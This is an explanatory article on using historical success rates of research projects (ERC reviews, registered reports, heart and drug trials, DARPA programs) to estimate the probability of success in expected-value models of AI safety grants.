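# Base rates of success for research projects, and their use in models of AI safety grants

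## What is a base rate, and where does it enter a grant model?

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind that had a particular outcome. If 30 of 100 comparable research projects met their goals, the base rate is 30%. Those 100 projects are the reference class, the group of past cases used to calculate the rate. Base rates are useful to research funders because every decision to fund a project involves a forecast, stated or not, of whether it will succeed.

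The amount of money that depends on these forecasts has grown fast in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Donors gave about $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Many of the projects attempt something new, so applicants and funders often estimate the probability of success by intuition.

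### A minimal grant model

The simplest model of a grant has three inputs:

expected value = (probability of success × value if successful) − cost

The example below is a $100,000 grant for a project whose success the funder would value at $1 million. Only the probability of success changes.

| Probability of success | Gross estimate | After the $100,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
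| 10% | $100,000 | $0 |
| 20% | $200,000 | +$100,000 |

Doubling the probability of success doubles the gross estimate. In this example, it turns a grant that just breaks even into one that returns twice its cost. Few people can tell by intuition whether a project has a 10% or a 20% chance of success. A twofold error in the value of success would distort the estimate just as much, but the probability is easier to check because there is some record of whether past projects succeeded.

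*Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025) gives the formula that Coefficient Giving's staff use for global health grants. They multiply the benefits per year by the years of benefit and the chance of success, then divide by the cost. Some of the funder's program areas keep standard base rates for the chance of success, such as a 50% chance that a drug in a Phase 1 trial advances to Phase 2. Staff then adjust the base rate up or down for the specific grant.

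Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) describes a real case, a trial of a cheap statin as an added treatment for tuberculosis. Staff valued success at 54 billion "Open Phil dollars", a unit equal to the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. They put all costs at $7 million and the chance of success at 40%, which gives a return of about 3,000 times the cost, above the funder's bar of slightly over 2,000. More than a year later, staff thought 30% would have been more accurate. That change alone cuts the return to about 2,300, and below roughly 26%, the grant would have missed the bar. Staff also decided that the grant would bring the treatment forward by about three years instead of one, a larger correction, and the estimated return rose once all the corrections were included.

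### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked each member to privately write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team a little below average.

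The team carried on anyway. It finished the book eight years later, and nobody ever used it.

Fox had known the other teams' record all along but had still written down about two years. Kahneman treats this as the main point of the story in *Beware the 'inside view'*. The team had forecast from its own plan and progress, which is the inside view. Fox's second answer came from the record of similar projects, which is the outside view. No one on the team had considered failure, so in a grant model their forecast would amount to a 100% chance of finishing, while the record suggested 60%. One anecdote is weak evidence, Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke. Still, the figures were good enough to show that two years was far too short.

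Kahneman and Tversky (1977) drew the distinction under other names in their report *Intuitive Prediction*. They separated "singular" information about the case at hand from "distributional" information about outcomes in similar cases, and called forecasting from the first the internal approach and from the second the external approach. They argued that forecasters rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) uses the phrase "inside view" and attributes over-optimistic forecasts to anchoring predictions to plans and scenarios.

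A careful plan can mislead because a planner can judge every hazard correctly and still misjudge their combined risk. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather is good. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens may be large. With ten independent hazards of 5% each, the chance of avoiding all ten is only about 60%. The outside view avoids this calculation because the record of past buildings already includes the effects of strikes and storms.

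Kahneman and Tversky add that detailed knowledge of a case and deep involvement in it both make the record of other cases seem less relevant. A grant applicant normally has both. Kahneman and Tversky also concede that for some questions, such as when someone will find a cure for leukemia, there is little or no record of similar cases. A speculative AI safety project can seem like one of these at first, but a funder can find many more cases to count by asking how often small research teams finish what they propose.

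### From a base rate to a prior

A prior is the probability, or probability distribution, that a forecaster holds before weighing the details of a case. It often starts from a base rate, which is a count of past outcomes. But a prior is a belief, so a funder can hold one without any such count or build one from several.

People tend to neglect the base rate once they have a description of the specific case. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave volunteers short personality sketches and asked for the probability that each described an engineer. They told 85 people that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. When asked about someone they knew nothing about, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. When they had sketches to read, their average answers were 50% and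 55%. The gap should have been far wider, because a sketch that justifies an answer of 50% in the first group justifies about 84% in the second. One sketch, of a capable and well-liked man of 30, contained nothing relevant to his profession, so the groups should have answered 30% and 70% again. Both gave a median of 50%.

The strength of a piece of evidence about a grant is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the project will succeed than if it will fail. If successful and unsuccessful applicants write fluent proposals equally often, a fluent proposal has a ratio of 1 and should leave the prior unchanged. A higher ratio should raise the estimated probability of success, and a lower one should reduce it.

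### Four levels of success

A base rate is meaningless without a definition of success. One source may count every project that finished, and another only the treatments that reached patients. The four levels below are a way to sort figures that use different definitions, not a standard scale.

The example is a GPAI Policy Lab project on "proof of training", meaning methods that would let an AI developer prove facts about how it trained a model. The lab hopes to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

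| Level | Meaning | The proof-of-training project |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The team does the promised work | The lab builds prototypes |
| Result | The work finds or achieves what its backers hoped | The proofs work for the training of large models, at a bearable computing cost |
| Uptake | Others use it | An AI company, government institute or standards body pilots the method |
| Large payoff | It changes the problem it set out to address | Governments can check developers' claims about training, and this prevents dangerous projects |

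The lab could reach the first level but not the second, since nobody has yet shown that such proofs work at scale. Even if it reached the second, it might find no users.

The minimal formula assumes that a project would achieve nothing without the grant. Where that is false, the value of success should be multiplied by the amount the grant raises the probability of success. For example, *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, a 2026 exercise by the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimated the chance that a recognized outside body would use, extend, pilot or formally cite a project's work by the end of 2028. The estimate was 11% if a given donor contributed nothing and 27% if the donor supplied the full $2.47 million, a difference of 16 percentage points.

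The figure is uncertain even with the level fixed. FutureSearch gave the same question to Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, which estimated 28% for the no-donation case. The definition of uptake is also generous, because one formal citation is enough. A funder who cares only about working pilots would need a lower number.

### Why the levels are not interchangeable

Some projects succeed at one level but not the next. Kahneman's textbook was delivered but never taken up. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* reports that many of the funder's science projects complete their research without materially advancing the field. It also says that the funder's grants for gene drives, a genetic technique against malaria, have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives.

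Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of projects in some class deliver, half of those get the result they hoped for, 30% of those find users, and 10% of those produce a large payoff. A project's chances of reaching each stage are then 80%, 40%, 12% and 1.2%. If a funder considering a $100,000 grant values the large payoff at $5 million, the grant's expected value before subtracting its cost is 1.2% of $5 million, or $60,000, which is less than the grant. If the funder instead uses a study reporting that 80% of such projects "succeed", where succeeding means delivering, the estimate becomes $4 million. That is 67 times too high, even though the study and the arithmetic are both correct. The opposite mistake, using the rate of large payoffs as the chance that a team will finish its work, makes sound projects look hopeless.

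Each probability must therefore be paired with the value of the same level. The statin model does this by separating the 40% chance that the trials succeed from the 60% of adult patients expected to take the drug if the trials succeed. A funder can also give every level its own value. In a pilot that forecast the outcomes of science proposals, the Federation of American Scientists describes how to do this for milestones that build on one another. The extra value of each milestone is multiplied by the chance of reaching it, and the products are added. Suppose that in the invented example delivery is worth $20,000, a result adds $50,000, uptake adds $200,000 and the payoff adds $5 million. Multiplied by their probabilities, these values become $16,000, $20,000, $24,000 and $60,000. They total $120,000, so the grant now covers its cost.

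Projects do not always go through the stages in order. A team may show that its own idea fails, and others may still make good use of the negative result. A model that multiplies the probabilities of successive stages then needs a second branch to include this outcome.

### Simulated grants and deliberate long shots

The minimal formula gives one number and doesn't show the range of possible results. A Monte Carlo model shows that range by drawing each uncertain input at random many times. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, built one in 2023 to compare charitable projects, with 150,000 draws per input. If a project has a 30% chance of failure, the model makes it fail at random in about 30% of runs, rather than taking 30% off its value in every run. A failed run records no value, or sometimes harm. In such a model, the $100,000 grant with a 10% chance of producing $1 million would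 yield nothing in about 135,000 runs and $1 million in about 15,000. The average is still $100,000, but the simulation also shows how often the money achieves nothing. If the estimated probability is wrong, the results will be wrong too, however many draws the model makes.

Some funders practise hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few very large successes make up for the failures. As an illustration, Coefficient Giving compares a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths with another that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected values are equal. In its 2016 essay on the approach, Open Philanthropy said it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail". On this view, a low base rate is not in itself a reason to reject a grant, but how low it is still matters. If the second grant's chance of success were 1%,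 it would prevent only 50 deaths in expectation.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

A funder is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 40% of the events it rates at 40% occur. An internal review of roughly 1,000 predictions at Coefficient Giving found that events rated at about 40% had happened about 35% of the time. Hickman describes this as fairly well calibrated and slightly optimistic.

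The Brier score puts a single number on a set of forecasts. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that two of ten grants succeed:

- 20% for every grant: (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.16
- 60% for every grant: (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.32

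The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good grant from a bad one. The second does worse than someone who says 50% every time. A forecaster who systematically predicts better outcomes than occur has optimism bias.

The score also rewards that skill. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On today's scale, which is half of Brier's original, the forecasts scored about 0.10, better than the 0.21 from forecasting the base rate of 30% every time. A grantmaker's judgment therefore has to score better than using the base rate as the forecast for every grant.

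A forecast can be scored only if someone can determine the outcome. Delivery is usually easy to check, because the funder can see whether the work exists when the grant ends. FutureSearch's forecasts of uptake can't be scored until the end of 2028, and a forecast of a large payoff may never be scored.

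## How often do funded research projects produce the results they aimed for?

The European Research Council funds individual researchers in every field and selects them on scientific excellence alone. Since 2015, panels of scientists have graded what random samples of its finished projects achieved, and almost four in five projects earned one of the top two grades. Studies whose researchers had to define success in advance often do much worse, with success rates below 50%, but those rates measure whether a study met its predefined criteria, while the panels' grades measure what a project achieved.

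### The European Research Council's reviews

The panels use four grades: scientific breakthrough, major scientific advance, incremental contribution and no appreciable contribution. A breakthrough must have led to a new paradigm, rapidly changed an accepted one, or produced findings or tools that transformed how a field works. The published questionnaire has no similar definition of a major advance, the grade that panels give most often.

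The first review covered 199 projects. The panels found 43 breakthroughs, 99 major advances, 50 incremental contributions and 7 projects with no appreciable contribution (Havergal, *One in five ERC-funded projects ‘makes scientific breakthrough’*, 2016). The rounds of 2018, 2019 and 2020 each covered 225 projects. The yearly figures below come from the European Research Council (2021). The pooled figures come from the council's *The ERC pioneering years* (2024), which covers seven rounds and about 40% of the projects funded under its first program.

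| Round | Breakthrough | Major advance | Top two grades together | Incremental | No appreciable contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 21.6% | 49.7% | 71% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| 2016 | 24.7% | 47.9% | 73% | 26.3% | 1.1% |
| 2017 | 19.2% | 59.7% | 79% | 19.6% | 1.5% |
| 2018 | 15.9% | 59.0% | 75% | 25.1% | 0.0% |
| 2019 | 18.0% | 61.9% | 80% | 17.6% | 2.5% |
| 2020 | 17.9% | 63.5% | 81% | 17.7% | 0.9% |
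| All seven, 2015–2022 | 20% | 58% | 78% | 20% | 2% |

In a sample of 200, chance alone can easily put the observed rate five points above or below a true rate of 20%, so the changes in the breakthrough rate mean little. The share of major advances did rise, from just under 50% in the first two rounds to about 60% in the next four. The projects may have improved, or later panels may have given the grade more freely. It's impossible to tell which from the reviews, because each project is graded only once.

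For each round, the council's governing body chooses 25 panels of three or four scientists. They grade a project two years after it ends, which is about seven years after the council selected it. They read the original description of the work, the researcher's final report, a citation analysis and the publications. In the 2020 round, two or three members of each panel had served on the panels that choose projects for funding. At least one member had not, and that person had never held one of the council's grants and had not applied for one in the past five years. Nobody graded a project that they had helped to select.

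These rules deal with conflicts of interest over particular projects. But most graders had worked within the selection system whose results they were judging, and one stated purpose was to test whether that system picks excellent research. The council also left out a small number of projects with unusual circumstances, such as early termination, and some of those were probably failures.

The reviews did not compare funded projects with unfunded ones. Researchers who win these grants are among the strongest in Europe, and many might have done similar work with other money. Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council, writes in its 2024 report that the council could fund twice as much excellent research without lowering its standards. If so, many good applicants just missed out. Comparing their later work with that of the grant winners would show how much the grants added, but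 the panels did not do this.

The most important limitation for a grant model is that nobody scored the projects against their own aims. The panels had each project's original plan, but the final question had them grade the project "based on the scientific results". A team could miss its main goal and still earn a high grade by finding something else of value.

The reasons panels gave for low grades suggest that this happens. The European Research Council (2019) reports that in the 2018 round, over-ambition or a failed hypothesis was the main reason for 40% of the "incremental" grades, or about 10% of all projects. In the 2019 round, the same two reasons accounted for 36% of low grades, or about 7% of all projects (European Research Council, 2020). More hypotheses than this probably failed, since the panels rated most of the research as high-risk. According to the 2024 report, the low-graded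 teams whose hypothesis failed were the ones that could not find another approach. Teams that did find one presumably scored higher, so they are not counted here.

In the 2020 round, 88% of the projects that panels called high-risk and high-gain received one of the top two grades, compared with 81% of all projects. This difference may be due to how the panels rated risk. They did so after they knew the outcome, and a project that worked may look bolder in hindsight than one that didn't. The rating also combines risk with potential gain, which would favor important projects. In its report on the 2018 round, the council said that the small number of low grades among high-risk projects could mean that its funding panels had not taken enough risk.

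The success rate falls when success means practical effects rather than good science. In the 2020 round, panels judged that nearly half of the projects had already had at least a moderate effect outside science, for example on policy or industry. Havergal reports that just under 10% of projects in the first review had already had a large one. A funder could therefore take a success rate of 80% from the same set of reviews by counting major advances or better, 50% by counting at least moderate wider effects, 20% by counting only breakthroughs, or 10% by counting only large wider effects.

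### What happens when journals commit before the results

Psychologists have tested directly how much the timing of a journal's decision to publish affects the success rate. Researchers usually write up a study after they know its results, and a journal then decides whether to publish it. For a registered report, reviewers judge the question and method, and the journal decides whether to publish, before anyone knows the results.

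*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

No field is right about its hypotheses 96% of the time, so something must be filtering the ordinary literature. One filter is publication bias, the tendency of studies that find nothing to stay unpublished. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites research finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, but only 48% of negative ones. If 50 of 100 such trials were positive, readers would see 49 positive trials and 24 negative ones, and would calculate a success rate of 67% instead of 50%.

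Researchers can also try several outcomes or analyses and report the one that worked, which is known as p-hacking. Or they can look at the data first and then present what they found as their original hypothesis. In both cases the study did produce the reported result, but the researchers changed what they were aiming for after seeing the data.

Parapsychology, the study of claimed powers such as telepathy, gives a rough idea of how much success these practices can create, because the effects it studies may not exist. If they don't, about 5% of tests should still be positive by chance at the usual statistical threshold. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers in the field, found positive results in 11 of 131 registered tests (8%) and 66 of 232 unregistered ones (28%). A later analysis, *Study preregistration*, found higher rates but a similar gap, with positive results in 16% of registered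 tests and 47% of unregistered ones.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) found almost no gap between 193 preregistered psychology studies and 193 similar studies without preregistration. On average, 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the others. These studies used ordinary preregistration, in which researchers post their hypotheses and plans publicly before the study, but journal editors still see the results before deciding whether to publish.

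The studies disagree partly because they counted hypotheses differently. Scheel and colleagues used only the first hypothesis in each paper and accepted partial support as a success. Van den Akker and colleagues tried to include every hypothesis, so side questions lowered their success rate for ordinary papers. The preregistered studies were also larger, with a median of 216 participants against 116, which makes real effects easier to detect, though adjusting for size did not change the finding. Another difference, according to van den Akker and colleagues, is that ordinary preregistration leaves publication bias in place, because a study with a disappointing result can still go unpublished.

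Two earlier comparisons, which mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistered studies, found rates in between. Schäfer and Schwarz found 64% positive results with preregistration and 79% without, and Toth and colleagues found 48% and 66%. None of these studies assigned researchers to a format at random. People may choose registered reports for claims they already doubt, which would lower the rate of positive results for reasons unrelated to honesty. The 44% figure is therefore good evidence that the ordinary literature greatly overstates success, but not a precise measure of how often psychologists' ideas are right.

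Unlike a reader of journals, a funder knows about every project it paid for, including those that published nothing, so it can remove publication bias from its own records by counting them all. It can account for aims that changed during a project only if someone wrote down the original ones at the start.

### Large heart trials before and after registration

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funds large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 of these trials, each with direct costs above $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a statistically significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure meant to decide whether the treatment worked. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, 2 (8%) did.

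Reporting rules changed between the two groups of trials. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where investigators must name their primary outcome in advance. All 25 later trials were registered there before publication, but none of the 30 earlier ones were. Nearly a quarter of the earlier papers lacked a stated primary outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, patients on the treatment did significantly better on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main result at the end, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the 57% in the earlier period.

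Other things also changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the drop. They found no sign that later trials faced tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones tested the treatment against a placebo. But routine heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. The institute had also become more closely involved in running the trials, and it may choose questions whose answers are uncertain.

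The choice of primary outcome may also explain some of the drop, but it can't explain most of it. In their list of trials, about half of the earlier ones had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which is easier to change than the number of deaths. Only 4 of the 25 later trials did. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, about half of the earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

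The 8% comes from only 25 trials, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Fertility trials have succeeded more often. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials published in four leading medical journals from 2010 to 2025. Ten of them (29%) had a positive primary outcome, including 3 of the 12 most recent. Most of these trials compared a treatment with another active treatment, which is harder to beat than a placebo.

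A positive primary outcome does not always mean that patients benefited. SANDS, one of the two successful later heart trials, measured the thickness of an artery wall. The treatment improved it, but patients had no fewer heart attacks or other cardiovascular events, and they had significantly more side effects. Some failures were also very valuable. The Women's Health Initiative counts as a failure because it found that combined hormone therapy did harm. But an economic analysis that Kaplan and Irvin cite estimated that the research returned about $140 for every dollar spent, because it changed how doctors treated women.

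### Education trials that give no clear answer

Besides succeeding or failing, a study can end without a usable answer. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reanalyzed 141 large randomized trials of programs meant to raise school achievement. England's Education Endowment Foundation and a US government center commissioned the trials, which included more than 1.2 million students.

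The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations. Inglis explains that with an effect of this size, a randomly chosen student from the program would score higher than a randomly chosen student from the control group 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if the program had no effect.

The trials also measured these small effects imprecisely. The average confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, was 0.30 standard deviations wide. For a program with the average effect, the interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.21, so the program could be slightly harmful or several times more effective than measured. Inglis and Lortie-Forgues classed 40% of the trials as uninformative because the findings were about as consistent with the program working as with it not working.

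In Schools Week's *Most EEF trials don't tell us anything, say researchers*, Stephen Fraser, the foundation's deputy chief executive, replied that about half of its published projects had shown a positive impact on attainment. Whether that is impressive depends on what counts as positive, because about half of trials of programs with no effect would still show an estimate above zero.

Evans and Yuan (2022), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, collected 234 studies from low- and middle-income countries and found a median effect on learning of 0.10 standard deviations in the randomized trials. Effects were larger and more varied in small studies than in large ones, so a strong result from a small pilot is weaker evidence for a bigger project's success than it appears.

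### Drug development, phase by phase

Drug development has some of the best data on success rates of any kind of research, because companies must test each new drug in a fixed series of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group of people, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in a large group, after which the company applies for approval. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives success rates for 2014 to 2023 from its subsidiary Citeline. The last column below multiplies the success rates for the remaining steps.

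| Stage | Chance of passing this stage | Chance of eventual approval at the start of this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28% | 14% |
| Phase III | 55% | 51% |
| Regulatory review | 92% | 92% |

A drug has a 7% chance of approval when it enters Phase I and a 51% chance when it enters Phase III. Someone who quotes a success rate for "drug trials" without giving its start and end points could mean any number in the table. The rate for passing Phase I itself is also close to the 50% that Coefficient Giving uses as a standard base rate for that step.

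Norstella describes the 6.7% as an all-time low after a steady fall. IQVIA (2026), another health data company, found that success rates across the industry held steady in 2025. The overall rate is not known to a tenth of a percentage point. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, put the usual industry benchmark at 10% and argue that following drugs from phase to phase gives a biased estimate. They prefer to divide the number of drugs approved by the number that entered Phase I.

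These real rates compound like those in the invented four-level example. Each step has a success rate of about one in four or better, but the overall rate is below one in ten. Even after approval, doctors may not prescribe the drug.

### Why panels find 80% and fixed criteria find less than half

Grading panels and registered trials both assess results in the four-level scheme, but a panel counts any valuable science as a success, while a trial succeeds only if one named measure improves.

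Even when the quality of the work is the same, a project's chance of success depends heavily on how many hypotheses it tests and how many of them must be supported. Suppose a five-year project tests three independent hypotheses, each with a 44% chance of support, the rate in Scheel and colleagues' registered reports. The chance that at least one is supported is 82%, about the same as the share of projects that earned the top two grades in the 2020 round. The chance that all three are supported is 9%. For a funder who wants one particular hypothesis confirmed, the chance is 44%.

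Kaplan and Irvin's analysis of the 25 later heart trials gives a real example. Only 8% of the trials succeeded on the outcome that investigators had fixed in advance, while 48% succeeded on at least one other cardiovascular measure.

Different definitions of success probably do not explain the whole gap. The European Research Council picks the strongest few from a large field of applicants, while public bodies tend to run large trials on questions that experts disagree about. The council's projects might well succeed more often even under the same definition. We do not know how much of the gap would remain, because the council has never asked its panels to score projects against the aims in their proposals.

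A rate near 80% therefore suits a model that assigns value to any good science a very strong team produces. For a model that assigns value only to one stated result, such as a proof-of-training method that works for large AI models, the rates from registered reports and trials are more relevant, even though they come from distant fields. The 80% row in the table below does not support an applicant's promise of one specific result.

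| Source | Definition of success | Cases | Rate | Level of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havergal, first council review | Panel finds a breakthrough or major advance | 199 projects | 71% (breakthroughs alone: 22%) | Result, of any valuable kind |
| European Research Council, 2020 round | Same | 225 projects | 81% (breakthroughs alone: 18%) | Result, of any valuable kind |
| European Research Council, 2015–2022 | Same | About 40% of projects in the first program | 78% (breakthroughs alone: 20%) | Result, of any valuable kind |
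| European Research Council, 2020 round | Panel finds at least a moderate effect outside science | 225 projects | Nearly 50% | Roughly uptake |
| Scheel and colleagues, ordinary papers | Support for the first hypothesis | 152 papers | 96% | Result, open to change afterward |
| Scheel and colleagues, registered reports | Support for the first hypothesis | 71 papers | 44% | Result, fixed in advance |
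| van den Akker and colleagues, no preregistration | Average share of positive results | 193 studies | 68% | Result, open to change afterward |
| van den Akker and colleagues, preregistered | Average share of positive results | 193 studies | 69% | Result, fixed in advance, but publication not guaranteed |
| Kaplan and Irvin, before 2000 | Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 30 heart trials | 57% | Result, open to change afterward |
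| Kaplan and Irvin, 2000 or later | Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 25 heart trials | 8% | Result, fixed in advance |
| *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* | Positive primary outcome | 35 fertility trials | 29% | Result |
| Inglis | Trial gives an informative answer, good or bad | 141 education trials | 60% | Between delivery and result |
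| Norstella, Phase II | Drug passes Phase II | Drug programs, 2014–2023 | 28% | Result |
| Norstella, Phase I to market | Drug wins approval | Drug programs, 2014–2023 | 6.7% | Between result and uptake |

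## How often do DARPA and similar government programs deliver technology that gets used?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities to develop new technology for the US military, and it deliberately backs ideas that may not work. Its funding helped produce the internet and stealth aircraft. In 2001 a research team traced every DARPA program it could find that had begun in fiscal 1991. The team had expected about a quarter to have produced something that the military was using or building into a major new system, but two-thirds had.

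Defense officials call it "transition" when a technology passes from the research program to military or commercial users. Transition corresponds roughly to uptake in the four-level scheme, which is harder to achieve than the results that grading panels and clinical trials measure.

### The 18 programs of 1991

DARPA commissioned Richardson's *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001) from the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a nonprofit research institute. Richardson's team chose a single year's programs so that the sample would include failures as well as successes. Transition typically takes five to twenty years, so the team chose a year about ten years back, which was long enough ago for most programs to have succeeded or failed and recent enough that the records still existed.

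The team compared budget records, the director's statements and public calls for proposals to work out which programs were new. It then interviewed program managers, contractors and military contacts. It ended up with 18 programs but acknowledged that it might have missed some. It deliberately excluded only one, a counter-drug program that DARPA soon handed to the Justice Department.

By 2001, 12 of the 18 programs (67%) had transitioned a product, five had failed, and one was still in development. With such a small sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 87%.

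Half of the programs started with an advantage in getting their products adopted. Five were insertion programs, which existed to get technology into military systems faster, and four were consortia, in which companies shared the work and the cost. Seven of these nine transitioned a product (78%), compared with five of the other nine (56%). Richardson suggests that the consortia may have been more cautious because companies were spending their own money. The difference is only two programs, so it could also be due to chance. Even so, 56% is probably the better guide to a research project that starts without a plan for getting its product adopted.

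### Why working technology can go unused

Three of the six programs without a transition looked weak from the start. Richardson's team found that they had no clear objective, no transition plan, and little interest from the armed services. Others faced hard technical problems, including a fuel cell for underwater drones that DARPA and its industry partners gave up on after about six years.

The one insertion program that failed had achieved its technical aim. It cut the price of diamond, which carries heat away from electronics, from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. But the military services would have had to re-engineer most of their systems to use it, and overheating was not a serious enough problem to justify the expense. In the four-level scheme, the program produced a result but got no further.

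Timing also mattered. One of the 1991 consortia helped develop a type of small laser that became standard in fast internet equipment, with a market of $10 billion a year by 2001. Its program manager told Richardson's team that the technology might not exist if the program had started a year or two earlier or later, and that no one could have predicted the right moment.

Some technologies are used only after the original project has failed. In the 1970s DARPA developed a guidance sensor for an Army rocket, but the Army decided not to pay for the guided version. Engineers later toughened the sensor to survive being fired from a gun, and it went into the Copperhead artillery shell. Anyone counting successes after the Army's decision but before the sensor was used in Copperhead would have recorded a failure.

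### How much the successes mattered

Richardson's definition of transition is fairly generous. He counted a product if it was part of a system in use, or if a major development program had adopted it, even if no soldier had it yet. DARPA's role had to be substantial, but DARPA did not have to be the inventor or the main funder.

The team also rated each product's effect on the military. "Significant" meant only that the product had transitioned. "Very significant" meant widespread or important use, and "disruptive" meant that the product had dramatically changed how a service operates.

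| Definition of success | 1991 programs that met it | Share of all 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Any transition | 12 | 67% |
| At least very significant | 4 | 22% |
| Disruptive | 0 | 0% |

These ratings are the team's own judgments, and ten years may be too short to tell whether a product is disruptive. Zero out of 18 is also weak evidence that the true rate is close to zero. If one program in 20 were disruptive, a group of 18 would contain none about 40% of the time.

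The team gave the top rating to only six products from DARPA's first forty years, including the internet, stealth and large phased-array radars. DARPA owes much of its fame to these products.

The 1991 products also had a lower average rating than DARPA's other products of the 1990s. Richardson reads this as a sign that the year's programs may have been less risky than usual, which would help explain why so many transitioned.

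### 124 successes and no denominator

Besides following the 1991 programs, Richardson's team listed every unclassified product it could find that DARPA had passed to the military since 1958. It found 124, about 50 of them from the 1990s. The list shows that DARPA has produced a great deal, but we can't calculate a success rate from it, because nobody knows how many programs DARPA attempted in total.

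If DARPA started 18 programs every year in the 1990s, it started 180 in total, and 50 transitions would be a rate of 28%. This rough guess is well below the 67% for the 1991 programs.

The number of successes was also too low. The team had compiled its list from interviews, searches of DARPA's records, and more than 25 documents. When it later traced the 18 programs from 1991 one by one, it found that the list included only half of their successes. Using the list alone, the team would have reported a success rate of about 33% for those programs. If the list missed half of all transitions in the 1990s, the rough guess for the decade rises from 28% to 56%.

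Richardson gives several reasons why successes disappear from the record. A technology passes through many hands before it reaches a user, and companies often fail to mention that DARPA paid for the early work. The people who would remember have usually left DARPA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), program managers generally stay for three to five years, and about a quarter leave each year. If a product takes ten years to reach the military, its manager will usually have left by then.

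Searching harder for uses can also push the rate too high. Richardson's team relied heavily on interviews with people who had run the programs and had reason to present them as successes. Showing that someone used a product is also easier than showing that nobody did. So neither 33% nor 67% is a neutral measurement, and the difference between them comes entirely from how hard the team looked.

Dividing the total budget by the number of successes gives another measure, which does not require a count of attempts. DARPA had received about $60 billion, in 2001 dollars, and had produced about 140 known products, about 20 of them classified. That is roughly $430 million per product, or about half as much if the list missed half of the products. A funder that has lost track of its failed grants can still calculate its cost per success this way if it has a full list of successes.

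The lack of data on failures also makes it hard to explain why some projects succeed. Eleven of the 12 successful products from 1991 had at least reached the stage of a prototype tested in realistic conditions when they left DARPA. Richardson points out that judging how maturity affects a technology's chance of transition requires knowing how mature the failures were. If they were just as mature, maturity would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

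### Choosing an industry benchmark

Richardson's team took its expectation of about 25% from earlier figures on DARPA's transitions. It also had two other rates for comparison.

The Technology Reinvestment Project, a separate DARPA program, developed technology with both military and commercial uses. A 1996 study projected that 33% of its projects would transition into use. Richardson also reports that the program's 131 projects yielded nearly 49 products. If each product came from a different project, about 37% of the projects yielded a product.

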